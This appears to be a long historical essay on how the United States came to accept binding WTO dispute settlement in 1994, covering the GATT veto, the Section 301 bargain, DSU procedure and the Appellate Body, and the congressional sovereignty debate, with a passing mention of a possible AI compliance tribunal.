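# The United States and binding WTO dispute settlement, 1994–2026, and the prospects of an AI compliance tribunal

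## How trade disputes were judged before and after 1995

The World Trade Organization (WTO) began on 1 January 1995. Its member governments have promised one another to limit tariffs, subsidies and other measures affecting trade, and they use a common procedure to decide whether one of them has broken a promise. That procedure had unusual powers for an international one. A government could bring a case without the other side's consent, the loser could not block the ruling, and a loser that ignored it faced trade sanctions. The United States had asked for these powers, and Congress accepted them in December 1994 after a fight over national sovereignty. Twenty-five years later, the US government brought the WTO's appeals tribunal to a halt by blocking appointments to its empty seats. The episode is also evidence about how the United States might treat similar tribunals, such as one that judged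 whether states were complying with an international agreement on artificial intelligence.

### The GATT and the loser's veto

The WTO's predecessor was the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty meant as a stopgap until a larger International Trade Organization could absorb it. The United States never ratified that organization's charter, so the GATT had to continue alone, with almost no means of enforcing its rules. *The New WTO Dispute Settlement Procedure* (Hudec, 1999) describes the procedure that GATT members improvised in the 1950s. A complaint went to a panel of three to seven delegates from neutral countries, who wrote a report on whether the accused government had broken the rules. The report became legally binding only if the full membership adopted it.

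Before 1995, appointing a panel, adopting its report and approving the winner's request to impose sanctions all required consensus. The accused government took part in these decisions, so it could veto any of them.

Despite the veto, GATT members disposed of some 115 disputes in the 1980s and were still resolving more than 80% of their cases at the end of the decade, by Hudec's count. Accused governments nearly always let a case go ahead, because other members believed strongly that everyone was entitled to a hearing. A government that blocked a report still came under pressure to comply once the others agreed that the panel was right. Members authorised sanctions only once in the GATT's history, for the Netherlands against the United States in the early 1950s, and the Dutch never imposed them. Hudec had sat on five trade panels, and he concedes that much of his account rests on experience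 and off-the-record conversations. His case counts come from his own research, most of it published.

Members failed to adopt panel rulings more often in the GATT's last years. Of the last 29 rulings, from 1990 to 1995, 12 were not adopted, including six of the last nine. By then governments had already agreed in outline to give up the veto, and Hudec thinks this explains the increase. Governments had always had a reason to hold back, since a veto weakened a system they would need again, but that reason disappeared with a new system on its way.

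### The bargain over Section 301

The US government was more critical of the veto because it had won cases without result. The Clinton administration explained this complaint to Congress in 1994, in a text now published as the International Trade Administration's *WTO Statement of Administrative Action (Dispute Settlement Understanding)*. The United States had brought more GATT cases than any other country. It had obtained panel reports against the European Community over oilseeds, citrus and pasta, but the disputes then dragged on for years. The US government eventually imposed or threatened retaliation that the GATT had not authorised.

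The United States used Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. This section allows the United States Trade Representative (USTR), who negotiates trade agreements and argues American cases, to retaliate against foreign practices that violate a trade agreement. The USTR may also act against practices that break no agreement but that the USTR considers unreasonable and a burden on American commerce. In such cases the United States both brings the complaint and decides it.

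In the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988, Congress put dispute settlement first among the principal American aims for the Uruguay Round, the trade negotiations of 1986 to 1994 that produced the WTO. The aim, as recorded in the U.S. Code (1994), was to obtain "more effective and expeditious dispute settlement mechanisms and procedures". Congress also strengthened Section 301 by adding a "Super 301", which required the USTR to name priority foreign barriers and open investigations into them, and a "Special 301" for countries that failed to protect intellectual property. The European Community and other delegations regarded the new law as a gross violation of American obligations under the GATT, according to a September 1988 report from Geneva, *New U.S. Trade Law to Figure in GATT Council* (Raghavan, 1988).

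In December 1988 the negotiators agreed to make the creation of a panel almost automatic but kept the loser's right to veto the ruling, because they thought it pointless to force governments into judgments they would not accept. They reversed themselves within a year. Other governments had called a special session of the GATT Council to demand that the United States change its law, and the Americans replied that GATT procedure was too slow and too weak to protect them, above all because of the veto. According to Hudec, the other governments then offered to accept a tribunal whose rulings no loser could block if the United States accepted a legal duty not to impose Section 301 sanctions on its own judgment. The American negotiators would not guarantee that their country would always keep to that duty. They suggested that the pledge amounted to conceding that such sanctions would be illegal.

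The pledge became Article 23 of the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (DSU), the agreement that has governed WTO cases since 1995. Under Article 23, a member that believes another has broken the rules must use the common procedure, must not declare a violation on its own authority, and must obtain permission before retaliating.

Most governments saw the new procedure as protection against unilateral American action, while American officials expected to be the complainant more often than the respondent, according to Payosova, Hufbauer and Schott (2018), in *The Dispute Settlement Crisis in the World Trade Organization*. The administration told Congress that Section 301 would work better than before, because the United States could now win a case, wait out the deadline and retaliate with the WTO's permission. It also said that Section 301 would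 remain fully available against practices that the new agreements did not cover. The European Union later challenged Section 301 at the WTO and lost. Contrary to the American officials' expectation, the United States has been the complainant in fewer cases (124) than it has been the respondent (156), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Dispute Settlement in the WTO and U.S. Trade Agreements* (2021).

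The speed of the reversal in 1989 made Hudec pessimistic. Nothing in those months had made governments more willing to obey rulings. They faced an immediate breakdown if Washington carried out its new law, and a possible failure years later if they built a tribunal stricter than they could accept, and they chose the later risk. Hudec argued that political will had made the old system work despite its weak procedure, and that a strong procedure could not make up for a lack of political will.

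### A case from complaint to retaliation

A WTO case begins when the complaining government requests consultations. The other government must enter into them within 30 days, and if the dispute is not settled after 60 days, the complainant may ask for a panel (DSU Articles 4.3 and 4.7). By July 2005, only about 130 of nearly 332 cases had reached a full panel, according to *A unique contribution*, the WTO's introduction for the general public.

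The request for a panel goes to the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB), where all WTO members meet to deal with disputes. The accused government can block the request at the first meeting. At the second, the DSB sets up the panel unless everyone present agrees not to (Article 6.1). The WTO's staff then propose three panellists, or five if both sides want five. Citizens of the countries in dispute may not serve unless both sides agree. If the two sides cannot agree on names within 20 days, either may ask the WTO's Director-General to choose (Article 8).

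The panel reads two rounds of written argument, holds two hearings and shows the parties a draft for comment. It should give them its final report within six months (Article 12.8) and circulate the report to all members within nine months of the panel's creation (Article 12.9). The DSB then adopts the report within 60 days, unless a party appeals or the members unanimously reject it (Article 16.4). An appeal should take 60 days and must not take more than 90 (Article 17.5), and the DSB has 30 days to adopt the result (Article 17.14).

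A losing government has 30 days from the adoption of the ruling to say what it intends to do. If it cannot comply at once, it gets a "reasonable period of time". The parties can agree on the length or leave it to an arbitrator, whose guideline is a maximum of 15 months (Article 21.3). If the measure is still in force when the period ends, the loser must, on request, negotiate compensation, typically lower tariffs on other goods that the winner exports. If they reach no agreement within 20 days, the winner may ask to retaliate by "suspending concessions", which usually means raising tariffs on the loser's goods (Article 22.2). The DSB must grant the request within 30 days of the end of the compliance period unless all members agree to refuse. If the loser objects to the amount, arbitrators must settle it within 60 days of that date (Article 22.6).

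The table adds up the time for a case that goes through all these stages, counting a month as about 30 days and using the WTO's estimates for steps where the DSU sets no single time limit.

| Stage | DSU article | Time allowed | Running total in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 4.7 | 60 days | 60 |
| Creating the panel and choosing its members | 6.1, 8.7 | about 45 days | 105 |
| Panel's work, up to the final report to the parties | 12.8 | 6 months | 285 |
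| Circulation of the report to all members | Appendix 3 | 3 weeks | 306 |
| Adoption or notice of appeal | 16.4 | 60 days | 366 |
| Appeal | 17.5 | 60 to 90 days | 426 to 456 |
| Adoption of the appeal report | 17.14 | 30 days | 456 to 486 |
| Period for compliance | 21.3 | up to 15 months (guideline) | about 910 to 940 |
| Arbitration over the amount of retaliation | 22.6 | 60 days | about 970 to 1,000 |

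A government that contests a case at every stage can thus keep an illegal measure for about two years and eight months without missing a deadline. If the parties then dispute whether it has complied, the question goes back to a panel, the original one where possible, which can add 90 days (Article 21.5). The drafters did not say how this review fits with the 30-day limit for authorising retaliation. Governments have had to agree privately on which step comes first, as the Congressional Research Service's *Dispute Settlement in the World Trade Organization (WTO)* explained in 2012.

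Cases soon took longer than the rules allowed. The first ten WTO panels took between 226 and 455 days from their creation to the publication of their reports, while the ten most recent in 2019 took between 365 and 1,117 days, according to the Cato Institute's *Trade Justice Delayed Trade Justice Denied*. Appeals also lengthened. Seven of the first ten took 68 days or less, but ten that began from January 2015 took between 117 and 170 days, all over the absolute limit. South Korea's complaint about American duties on washing machines lasted from August 2013 to December 2017, with the panel stage alone taking 779 days. The Cato Institute suggests several causes, including more claims per case, a growing body of earlier rulings to argue over and more private lawyers, but doesn't claim to know how much each contributed.

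Delay matters because the winner of a WTO case gets no damages for trade lost while the case was running. A government can therefore break the rules for three years or more and then comply without penalty.

### The Appellate Body

The GATT had no appeals. The negotiators added them because WTO members would now adopt panel reports almost automatically, so mistakes by a panel of three people, most of them with other full-time jobs, would be nearly impossible to stop. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal of seven. They act as judges, but the DSU avoids that word and calls them "persons" or members.

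Three of the Appellate Body's seven members hear each case, in rotation (Article 17.1). Members serve four-year terms, and the DSB may reappoint each of them once (Article 17.2). They must be recognised authorities in law and international trade, have no ties to any government and, as a group, broadly represent the WTO's membership (Article 17.3). Payosova and colleagues describe an unwritten custom under which the United States and the European Union could each count on a seat. Individual members' opinions in the reports are anonymous (Article 17.11).

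An appeal may concern only "issues of law covered in the panel report" and the panel's legal interpretations (Article 17.6). The Appellate Body can uphold, modify or reverse the panel's conclusions on these points, but it is not supposed to reweigh the evidence. Law and fact proved hard to separate. The Appellate Body must address every issue the parties properly raise, and it often reviewed the facts as well when a party challenged how the panel had handled them.

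The negotiators also limited what rulings may do. Under Article 3.2, rulings "cannot add to or diminish the rights and obligations provided in the covered agreements", meaning the WTO treaties to which the procedure applies. Article 19.2 repeats the ban, naming panels and the Appellate Body. Yet under Article 3.2 the system must also clarify those agreements, using the customary rules of treaty interpretation. The two instructions are easy to reconcile when a text is clear, but negotiators left many passages in trade agreements vague because they could not agree. When judges settle the meaning of such a passage, the losing party can plausibly see a new obligation in what the winner considers a clarification.

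WTO members could not easily overrule the Appellate Body's interpretations. They may do so by a three-fourths vote, but they habitually decide by consensus, and they can amend the Dispute Settlement Understanding itself only by consensus. An interpretation that most governments disliked could therefore stand as long as a few of them found it useful.

### Two kinds of consensus

The DSB takes all its decisions by consensus. Under the DSU, a consensus exists if no member present at the meeting formally objects to the proposed decision (Article 2.4 and its footnote), so silence counts as assent.

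Under the GATT, losing governments could block decisions that required consensus. The WTO's negotiators reversed the rule for these decisions. The Dispute Settlement Body now sets up a panel, adopts a ruling or authorises retaliation unless there is a consensus against doing so. Lawyers call this negative consensus, or reverse consensus. To stop a ruling, the loser must persuade every other member present to reject it, including the government that won, so adoption is automatic in practice.

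The negotiators left the ordinary consensus rule in place for appointments to the Appellate Body. Under Article 17.2, "the DSB shall appoint" its members, with no special voting rule, so a candidate takes office only if no WTO member objects. This positive consensus gives each government a veto over each judge. The same article appears to impose a duty to fill vacancies "as they arise", but the DSU has no fallback if members fail to do so. The Director-General can appoint panellists when the parties to a case cannot agree on them, but nobody has that power for the Appellate Body.

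A government that loses a case can thus do nothing about the ruling itself, but it can stop the Appellate Body from hearing later appeals by objecting to every candidate for judge. It need not propose an amendment, win a vote or leave the organisation. Judges serve four-year terms, so if none are replaced, the body eventually has fewer than the three it needs to hear an appeal. Once a party has appealed, the DSB may not consider the panel's report until the appeal is complete (Article 16.4), so the report cannot be adopted while nobody can hear the appeal. When the Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019, losing parties therefore regained the veto that the negotiators had abolished.

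### What a ruling can and cannot do

When a panel or the Appellate Body finds a violation, it recommends that the government bring its measure into line with the agreement. It may suggest how, but the suggestion is not binding (Article 19.1). Neither body can strike down a law, order a payment or fine anyone.

The Statement of Administrative Action says that WTO reports have "no binding effect under the law of the United States". Federal agencies and state governments need not follow them, and only Congress can change a statute that a panel has found to violate WTO rules. Where existing law leaves an agency some discretion, Congress provided a shorter route for certain import duties, chiefly those on goods sold at unfairly low prices or with the help of subsidies. The USTR may ask the Commerce Department to reconsider a duty in light of a WTO report, and may then decide whether to put the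 new result into effect. Any change applies only to later imports.

The only sanction is the loss of trade benefits, which must be equivalent to the harm the violation causes (Article 22.4). For example, if an illegal import ban cost the winning country $100 million a year, that country could withdraw benefits worth at most $100 million a year. It should retaliate first in the same sector, then in other sectors under the same agreement, and only in serious circumstances under another agreement (Article 22.3). The United States wanted this last option so that it could answer the copying of American films or drugs with tariffs on ordinary goods. Retaliation must end when the violation does.

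Members that lost disputes mostly complied, at least by the WTO's own count, which its 20th-anniversary brochure put at about 90% of cases. That figure includes late compliance, and it does not show how many of the rulings required politically painful changes.

In 1994 the administration said a losing country could change its law, offer compensation, reach some other settlement, or do nothing and accept retaliation. The DSU partly supports this view, since nobody can compel a government to change its law, but its drafters ranked the choices. The parties must accept an adopted appeal ruling "unconditionally" (Article 17.14), and compensation and retaliation are temporary measures, neither preferable to full compliance (Article 22.1). A country that offers compensation or accepts retaliation must still comply under international law, and its case stays on the DSB's agenda until the members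 consider the matter resolved.

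## The 1994 argument over sovereignty

In 1994 the Clinton administration had a political reason to stress that a country that lost a WTO dispute could choose not to comply and accept retaliation instead. Its opponents were telling Congress that the WTO would place foreign judges above American law. The United States had signed the Uruguay Round agreements in Marrakesh on 15 April 1994, but it could not join the new organization until Congress passed an implementing bill. Under the "fast track" procedure for trade agreements, neither house could amend the bill, and the Senate could debate it for no more than 20 hours.

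### The coalition against the WTO

The opponents came from both ends of American politics. On the right were the columnist Pat Buchanan, who had sought the Republican presidential nomination in 1992; the senators Jesse Helms and Strom Thurmond; and the activist Phyllis Schlafly. On the left, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader campaigned against the agreement with Public Citizen, the group he had founded. The businessman Ross Perot, who won nearly a fifth of the presidential vote in 1992, had fought the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) in 1993 and now opposed the WTO. The Democratic senators Robert Byrd of West Virginia and Ernest Hollings of South Carolina also opposed the WTO. In the Baltimore Sun article *World Trade Organization: A World Government?*, Lyle Denniston (1994) saw the dispute as a repeat of the bitter fight over rule by foreigners that had divided Congress in the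 late 1940s and early 1950s.

The agreement's opponents feared different things. Nader told a House committee in February 1994 that it would strengthen "a world economic government dominated by giant corporations". Phyllis Schlafly's column *State Attorneys General Ask Questions About WTO* warned against an "Economic United Nations" in which poor countries would outvote the United States and take its money and jobs. These fears were hard to reconcile, but both Nader and Schlafly objected to a tribunal whose members American voters could neither choose nor remove. Hollings, whose state made textiles, talked mostly about employment. He predicted that 93,000 garment workers in New York would lose their jobs.

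Thurmond collected the objections in a resolution he offered on 13 July 1994 with Helms and two other Republicans, Larry Pressler and Larry Craig. He wanted the Senate to call for a 90-day pause before the administration sent its bill to Congress. Patrick Leahy, the Democrat managing the spending bill that Thurmond had attached the resolution to, answered that the pause would end any chance of approving the agreement that year. The Congressional Record's *Foreign Operations, Export Financing, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 1995* (1994) contains the resolution's 24 findings and the speeches for and against it.

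The supporters were also a mixed group. Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, both backed President Clinton. Heritage's Joe Cobb was amused that conservatives were repeating Nader's arguments, and he replied to them and to Nader in *The Real Threat to U.S. Sovereignty* (Cobb, 1994).

### What people meant by sovereignty

John H. Jackson, a leading trade law scholar and a supporter of the agreement, testified at the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's June 1994 hearing on the WTO and American sovereignty. He later wrote an essay on the year's debate and developed its argument in *Sovereignty-Modern* (Jackson, 2003). He complained that politicians and interest groups often use the word "sovereignty" to avoid analysis. The word can mean a state's monopoly of power over its territory, the equality of nations or a right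 against outside interference. Jackson proposed the more practical question of which level of government, national or international, should have the power to make a particular decision. He also criticized international elites who assume that the international level is always better.

In 1994, people used "sovereignty" to refer to at least three concerns. Some meant legal supremacy, or whose rules American courts and officials must follow. Others meant practical freedom of action, or what Congress could do without facing adverse consequences. The third concern was democratic accountability, or whether voters could remove or overrule the people who made a decision. A country can keep full legal supremacy and still lose some freedom of action and accountability. The WTO's defenders were most convincing on legal supremacy, while many of the critics' better arguments were about the other two.

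The House Republican Dick Armey had offered a general answer to such worries during the NAFTA debate, and Cobb repeated it in *A Guide to the New GATT Agreement* (1994). Armey argued that any agreement restricts a government's choices, because choosing one policy rules out the alternatives. He saw this as an exercise of sovereignty, not a limit on it. The argument is weaker when other people will decide later what the agreement requires than when a government knows what it has agreed to.

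### Foreign judges and American law

The critics said, in broad terms, that a foreign government could challenge any American law as a trade barrier. Three trade lawyers would hear the case behind closed doors, without having to apply the US Constitution or American standards of due process. If they ruled against the law, the United States would have to repeal it or face sanctions. Buchanan called the WTO a "supreme court of trade", a phrase with unpleasant associations for conservatives still angry about *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion decision.

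Cobb replied that a WTO ruling, unlike a Supreme Court judgment, would have no force in American law until Congress acted on it. Robert Bork, a conservative former judge, also saw no threat to sovereignty, because no international agreement could bind the United States against its will. Cobb compared the GATT to a chess club, where a member who breaks the rules does not get arrested but the others may refuse to play. He also pointed out that a trade sanction is a tariff, so the winning country taxes its own people when they buy the loser's goods.

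This reply was correct about legal supremacy, but the administration went further and presented compliance as optional. Rufus Yerxa, the deputy US Trade Representative, did so before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 14 June 1994, according to *Section 102 of the Uruguay Round Agreements Act* (Wilson, 1997). Two days later, Reuters quoted Peter Sutherland, the head of the GATT, as saying that governments that claimed a sovereign right to reject rulings were choosing "to be above the law whenever it is inconvenient" and would not have that option in the WTO. Thurmond read Sutherland's words to the Senate.

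On the last day of debate, 1 December 1994, Hollings found the weak point in the supporters' case (Congressional Record, *Uruguay Round Agreements Act*, 1994). Supporters were promising that nobody had to obey a WTO ruling. Hollings said they "cannot have it both ways," because Japan would not have to obey one either, and the agreement would not open a single closed market.

The defenders could have argued consistently that a ruling would put the same pressure on every country, through embarrassment and the threat of lost trade, and that the United States would gain if other countries gave way more often than it did. But they would then have had to drop the claim that rulings would leave Congress as free as before. Cobb came close to making this argument. He thought the real power of a ruling was to embarrass a country that had been caught cheating, and he admitted there was a good chance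 that Congress would change American law after the United States lost a case. He welcomed this because he thought most of the laws at risk were favours to lobbyists.

Jackson rejected the idea that compliance was optional. He told a Senate subcommittee in *U.S. Interests and Experience in the WTO Dispute Settlement System* (2000) that if it were, rich countries could always buy their way out of their obligations, particularly those they owed to small countries.

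The complaint about secrecy was mostly accurate. Panels deliberated in private, held closed hearings and kept the parties' written arguments confidential, although each government could publish its own. The critics left out the right of appeal, but appeal proceedings were also confidential. Telling voters that the tribunal could not repeal a law did not help them see how it reached its decisions.

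### One vote and no veto

Thurmond's resolution objected to the WTO's voting rules. The United States would have one vote among an initial 117 members, the same as St Kitts with its 60,000 people, while the European Union's members would have 12. The United States would hold less than 1% of the votes and pay almost 20% of the costs. It had been more careful when it joined other bodies, with a veto in the UN Security Council and a share of votes in the International Monetary Fund that reflected its economic weight. Schlafly also compared the single US vote with those of Cuba and Haiti.

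Thurmond also told senators that members would vote on the WTO's rulings, in most cases by simple majority. He was mistaken, because negative consensus applied to rulings. Members could vote on changes to the rules, but the agreement protected a reluctant country quite well. Changes to members' substantive rights and duties would need a two-thirds vote and, as Cobb noted, would bind only those members that accepted them. Craig pointed to a provision under which a three-fourths majority could require a country that refused an important amendment to get the other members' permission to stay, though no majority could make it accept the new rule.

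Jackson said in his 2000 testimony that the negotiators had added many of these limits in the final months of the talks in order to protect sovereignty. The three-fourths vote for an official interpretation was harder to reach than it looked, because it was counted against the full membership and a quarter of the members often missed important meetings. The agreement's language and long practice under the GATT also suggested that members could not use ordinary decisions to impose new obligations on one another. Cobb called the whole argument about voting a distraction, and he was right as far as new rules were concerned. The critics had a stronger case when they complained, as Craig did, that the United States would lose its veto over rulings.

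The protections against majority rule also made it hard for members to correct the judges, a problem few people discussed in 1994. Jackson told the Senate six years later that the GATT's procedure had given rulings a kind of political approval, because a council of governments reviewed each panel report and sometimes declined to adopt it. The WTO had no such check, and no practical equivalent of the laws and constitutional amendments with which many countries can overrule a supreme court. Jackson thought well of the first Appellate Body members, who had been cautious and respectful of national decisions, but he reported a concern that they had ended up with too much power.

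None of the 24 findings in Thurmond's resolution mentions the Appellate Body. The senators worried more about small countries outvoting the United States, which the agreement made difficult, than about judges whom the members could not overrule. Armey's argument about choosing one policy over another does not cover those judges' rulings, because Congress could consent in 1994 to the agreement's text but not to interpretations that nobody had yet written. In *Sovereignty-Modern*, Jackson asks whether an institution may bind its members through case law that develops against their wishes, and he counts this among the serious questions about sovereignty.

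### The states' objections

State governments raised the most careful objections. On 6 July 1994 Michael Carpenter, the attorney general of Maine, wrote to President Clinton on behalf of the attorneys general of 42 states, Puerto Rico and the Northern Mariana Islands. They asked for a meeting and listed questions about the agreement, but did not ask him to reject it. They wanted to know whether the federal government would really consider accepting sanctions or would press states to change laws that lost at the WTO, and whether states could help defend their own laws. They also asked what would happen to state rules on pesticides and recycling that were stricter than the federal ones, and to contracts reserved for local firms. They saw a conflict of interest in the office of the US Trade Representative, which promoted exports and would now have to defend state laws as well. They said some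 foreign governments had already picked out state laws to challenge.

When Idaho's tax commissioners wrote to Craig that May, they had in mind "Beer II", a dispute in which a GATT panel had ruled against a Minnesota law that gave small breweries a tax break wherever they were located. Minnesota would have to end the tax break or extend it to large Canadian brewers. The commissioners said there had been no evidence of discrimination by nationality, but the US Trade Representative chose not to block the ruling and encouraged states to comply with it.

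State tax officials also warned that a WTO ruling, though not binding on the federal government in American courts, might end up binding the states. The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law and limits the states' power to interfere with foreign commerce. A foreign company could therefore sue a state in an American court, present the WTO ruling as evidence of national trade policy and ask the judge to strike down the state's law. Two associations of tax officials asked Congress to prohibit such private suits, bar the use of panel findings as evidence and let only the federal government bring such challenges.

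Congress met much of this request in section 102 of the Uruguay Round Agreements Act, which implemented the WTO agreements. Private parties may not use the agreements to challenge a state law in court, and only the federal government may sue to have a state law struck down for conflicting with them. The act, reprinted in the U.S. Copyright Office's *The Uruguay Round Agreements Act of 1994*, also requires the administration to consult the states and notify their governors.

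Wilson thinks section 102 gives the states little protection, because the threat comes from the federal government. States may not negotiate with foreign governments, so they depend on the federal government to defend them. Under GATT, it could do so by blocking a ruling against a state law. In the WTO, it would face retaliation against American exports for as long as the state law remained in force, which would give it a reason to turn against the state. The attorneys general had asked for a guarantee on this point, but section 102 does not contain one.

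In *GATT and NAFTA*, a 1995 law review article, Straight found the safeguards sufficient. He argued that a country needs a single trade policy and that the Constitution already gives the federal government the leading role in making it. Seay and Smith pointed out in *A Free Trade Partnership*, a 1994 Heritage paper on why governors wanted the agreement, that the governors' interests also differed from those of the attorneys general.

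### Tuna, dolphins and consumer protection

Nader argued that trade rules would weaken laws on food, car safety and the environment without anyone having to repeal them openly. The Texas Observer (1994) reported that European officials had already complained about American rules on fuel economy, nutrition labels and recycling. But the opponents' best evidence was two GATT rulings about tuna.

Fishing fleets in the eastern Pacific catch yellowfin tuna by setting nets around the dolphins that swim above them, and many of the dolphins drown. Under the Marine Mammal Protection Act, Congress had restricted the practice for American boats and banned imports of tuna from countries whose fleets killed dolphins at much higher rates than the American fleet. Mexico challenged the ban, and in 1991 a GATT panel ruled in its favour. The GATT allowed a country to apply its own product standards to imports,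 but the panel held that the American law regulated how people caught the tuna and not the tuna itself. The panel also decided that the GATT's exceptions for measures that protected animal life or conserved natural resources did not cover animals outside the country's own jurisdiction. It did uphold the rules for "dolphin safe" labels.

A second panel ruled against the United States in mid-1994, while Congress was considering the WTO. The European Community had complained because the law also banned tuna from countries that bought tuna from fleets like Mexico's. This time the panel accepted that a country might protect animals beyond its borders, but it still ruled against the ban because it found that the United States was using the ban to force other governments to change their policies.

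GATT members adopted neither report. Mexico did not press for adoption of the first because it was negotiating NAFTA with the United States, and the American ban stayed in place. Under WTO rules, both reports would have become binding almost automatically. The exceptions that the two panels had read narrowly carried over to the WTO with their wording unchanged.

Mickey Kantor, the US Trade Representative, replied that the agreement fully protected American sovereignty. Section 102 of the implementing act also provides that nothing in the act changes federal laws on health, the environment or worker safety unless the act says so. These assurances covered what American courts would enforce, but Nader was concerned that Congress might weaken a law, or never pass it, to avoid sanctions. The tuna rulings made his concern reasonable, but they did not show how WTO judges would decide, because the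 new Appellate Body could read the exceptions more generously than the GATT panels had.

Cobb answered Nader more directly. He argued that trade rules threatened the influence that lobbyists and activists had built in Washington, and that ordinary Americans would gain if they lost it. His example was steel. Producers lobbied for limits on imports, although the firms that stamped and shaped steel employed more than 300,000 people, twice as many as the steel industry. When a foreign government challenged a steel tariff, it would in effect be speaking for those firms as well. This argument is good for steel tariffs but weaker for the tuna ban, which Congress had passed to save dolphins.

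### Section 301 and trade remedies

Thurmond's resolution stated that the WTO agreement "prohibits unilateral action by the United States", including action against unfair foreign trade practices. This was largely true of anything the agreements covered, because of Article 23. Critics could reasonably call the bargain over Section 301 a poor one. The United States had the world's largest market and could often get its way with a threat, and it was trading that power for equal treatment before a tribunal.

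In his *Guide*, Cobb saw this as the critics' main concern. He replied that the United States had acted alone in the past because the GATT did not cover many of the problems it faced. With rules on services, investment and patents, the United States would have somewhere to bring its complaints. He did not think a country impaired its sovereignty by agreeing to go to arbitration before imposing a tariff.

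Some supporters of the WTO agreed that it would reduce sovereignty and welcomed the loss. In an April 1994 editorial, the International Herald Tribune wrote that the WTO meant "a loss of congressional sovereignty" and that this would be "no bad thing" if it restrained the protectionists in Congress. Thurmond read the editorial aloud in the Senate, presumably because he thought the admission would help his side.

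The agreement also affected trade remedies, the extra duties and other limits that governments put on dumped, subsidised or surging imports. American steel and textile companies relied on them. One advantage Cobb listed was that exporters could now ask the WTO to review other countries' anti-dumping duties. Foreign exporters, acting through their own governments, could challenge American duties in the same way. US negotiators had foreseen this risk and obtained a rule that, in dumping cases, panels had to accept a national authority's interpretation if it was one of several the text allowed. The rule would help only when the WTO's judges agreed that a text had more than one possible meaning.

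### Treaty or statute

The Constitution allows the president to make treaties if two-thirds of the senators present agree. The administration instead asked both houses to approve the Uruguay Round agreements by simple majority, as they had approved NAFTA the year before. The Senate vote on NAFTA was 61 to 38, five votes short of two-thirds.

Laurence Tribe, a constitutional scholar at Harvard, argued in a letter to the Justice Department on 5 October 1994 that the agreement would shift so much power away from state and local governments that it needed the Senate's consent as a treaty. Treaties need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, where each state has two senators whatever its population, so a group of small states can block a treaty that threatens them. They lose this protection if the president can choose to seek simple majorities instead. Hollings complained that the Senate could attach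 reservations to a treaty, as it could have done with the arms control agreements he cited, but could not alter a word under fast track.

Bruce Ackerman of Yale and other scholars wrote to the Justice Department in reply on 11 November. In a study of NAFTA, Ackerman and Golove argued that presidents and Congress had developed a second procedure during the twentieth century, in which majorities of both houses could commit the country to an international agreement, and that this procedure had displaced the Treaty Clause. Tribe did not accept that practice could amend the Constitution's text.

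Narrower reasons also supported treating trade as a special case. The Constitution gives Congress power over tariffs and foreign commerce, and a treaty would bypass the House's particular role in raising revenue. The Congressional Research Service (2008) adds that the Senate voted 76 to 16 in 1993 to extend the president's authority to conclude the Uruguay Round under the majority procedure. More than two-thirds of senators had arguably accepted that procedure in advance.

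The Justice Department sided with the administration. Its opinion of 22 November 1994, *Whether Uruguay Round Agreements Required Ratification as a Treaty*, replied to Tribe's later papers and Senate testimony and concluded that Congress could approve the agreements by statute. Tribe modified his position in a letter to Senate leaders six days later. A comment in the American Journal of International Law, *Exclusive Treaty Power Revisited*, found no clear line in either the constitutional text or the precedents. The Constitution forbids the states to make treaties but lets them make "agreements" with Congress's consent, so the framers knew of international bargains that were not treaties, but they did not say which kind a trade agreement was.

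The Made in the USA Foundation and the steelworkers' union later challenged NAFTA on the same ground in *Made in the USA Foundation v. United States*, a case Brass describes, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether such an agreement must be a treaty. The question had little practical effect on the WTO agreement, because more than two-thirds of the Senate voted for it anyway.

### Gingrich's change of position

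Newt Gingrich, then the second-ranking Republican in the House, took the sovereignty argument seriously but still voted for the agreement. In April 1994, according to the Herald Tribune editorial, he wanted to remove the WTO from the agreement. At a House hearing that summer, he called the decision "transformational" and asked supporters to be honest about the size of the change. He said the United States was giving significant practical authority to a new organization, and that Congress had turned away from similar bodies in the 1940s and 1950s, but that he was leaning towards approval.

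By November the Republicans had won control of Congress and Gingrich was about to become Speaker. He now said that rejecting the agreement "would have catastrophic consequences" for the American and world economies, The Moscow Times reported in *Gingrich Backs GATT*. The GAO's *The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (1994), a July report to Congress, had also concluded that the Uruguay Round should benefit the US economy overall. Gingrich still believed that the WTO would take power from Washington, but he thought staying out would do more harm. He wanted Congress to be able to reconsider its decision every five years.

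Other defenders relied on the possibility of leaving. A member could withdraw on six months' notice, and even Thurmond listed withdrawal first among the choices open to a country that had lost a case. On the day of the Senate vote, Dole called sovereignty "a red herring", arguing that the United States could fix matters if the WTO trampled on its rights. But withdrawing over one bad ruling would be drastic, since the country would give up its rights under all the agreements. Benjamin Cardin, a Democratic congressman who voted on the agreement in 1994, later called withdrawal a "nuclear option" in the Congressional Record's *Withdrawing Approval of the United States* (2005).

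The defenders' remaining argument was that the United States won most of its cases. But it had won them as a complainant, and governments bring the cases they expect to win. The record was therefore poor evidence of how American laws would fare when other governments chose which laws to challenge.

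## The deal that carried the agreement through Congress, November–December 1994

The argument about sovereignty ran all year, but Congress had little time left to settle it. President Clinton sent Congress the implementing bill on 27 September 1994 (Gibbons 1994, *Statement of Administrative Action on the Uruguay Round Trade Agreements*). The midterm elections were six weeks away, and the WTO was due to open on 1 January 1995.

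### Fast track and the delay

Under fast track, Congress gave up its power to amend a trade agreement's implementing bill and promised to vote on it within a fixed time. Without these commitments, other governments would have had little reason to make their best offers, since any amendment could have reopened an agreement among more than a hundred countries. The bill needed only a simple majority in each house, and the limit on debate prevented opponents from filibustering it in the Senate.

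Members of Congress therefore had to get what they wanted before the president formally submitted the bill. The administration drafted it jointly with the trade committees, and the Senate Finance Committee endorsed the agreement that summer. The committee also set back Clinton's request for similar treatment of future agreements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Panel Backs GATT* (1994). John McCain, a Republican who supported the agreement, complained that the drafters had padded the bill to win votes. He pointed to new rules of origin for imported textiles and a clause requiring the president to seek WTO talks on workers' rights. Members could not remove these provisions once the bill reached the floor.

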